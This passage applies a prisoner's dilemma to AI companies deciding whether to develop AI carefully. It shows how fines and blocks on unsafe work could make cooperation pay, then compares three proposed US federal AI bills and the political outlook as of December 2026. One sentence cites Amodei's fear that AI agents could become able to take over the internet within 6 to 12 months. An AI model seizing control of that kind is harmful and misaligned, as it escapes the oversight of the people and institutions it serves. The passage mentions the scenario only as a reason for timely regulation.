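In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two careful companies get 3 each. Suppose a regulator has a 40% chance of catching companies that defect, and if both defect, it catches both or neither. It could fine each offender 2. It could also block the unsafe work, which would leave each company with 3, minus any fine it owes.

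| Rule | Careful alone | Defecting alone | Both defect | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | 1 | Defect |
| Fine | 0 | 3.2 | 0.2 | Defect |
| Fine and block | 1.2 | 2.8 | 1 | Cooperate |

If cheating is punished with both a fine and a block, each company does better by being careful whatever its rival does, so the companies do not need to trust each other. The fine reduces what a company gains by cheating, and the block also protects the careful company from being overtaken. A fine alone would work only if the chance of getting caught were above 50%, but adding a block lowers that threshold to about 33%.

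### The federal bills

Three proposals in Congress would let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and that none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What distinguishes it | Likely effect on cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Companies would know less about what the law requires of their rivals |
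| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before an advanced model's release | A company would gain little by rushing an unsafe model to market, but could still race internally |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions, and possible limits on capability growth | Cheating would be riskier even before release |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the rule in the example, but most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would start around July 2028. The 6 to 12 months in which Amodei feared that AI agents could become able to take over the internet would have ended well before then.

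None of the three was law by 4 December 2026. Eleven other or related AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In November, President Trump told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations*. Until Congress acts, the companies can share warnings and tests at fairly low legal risk, but each would be legally safer deciding on its own how fast to develop AI.
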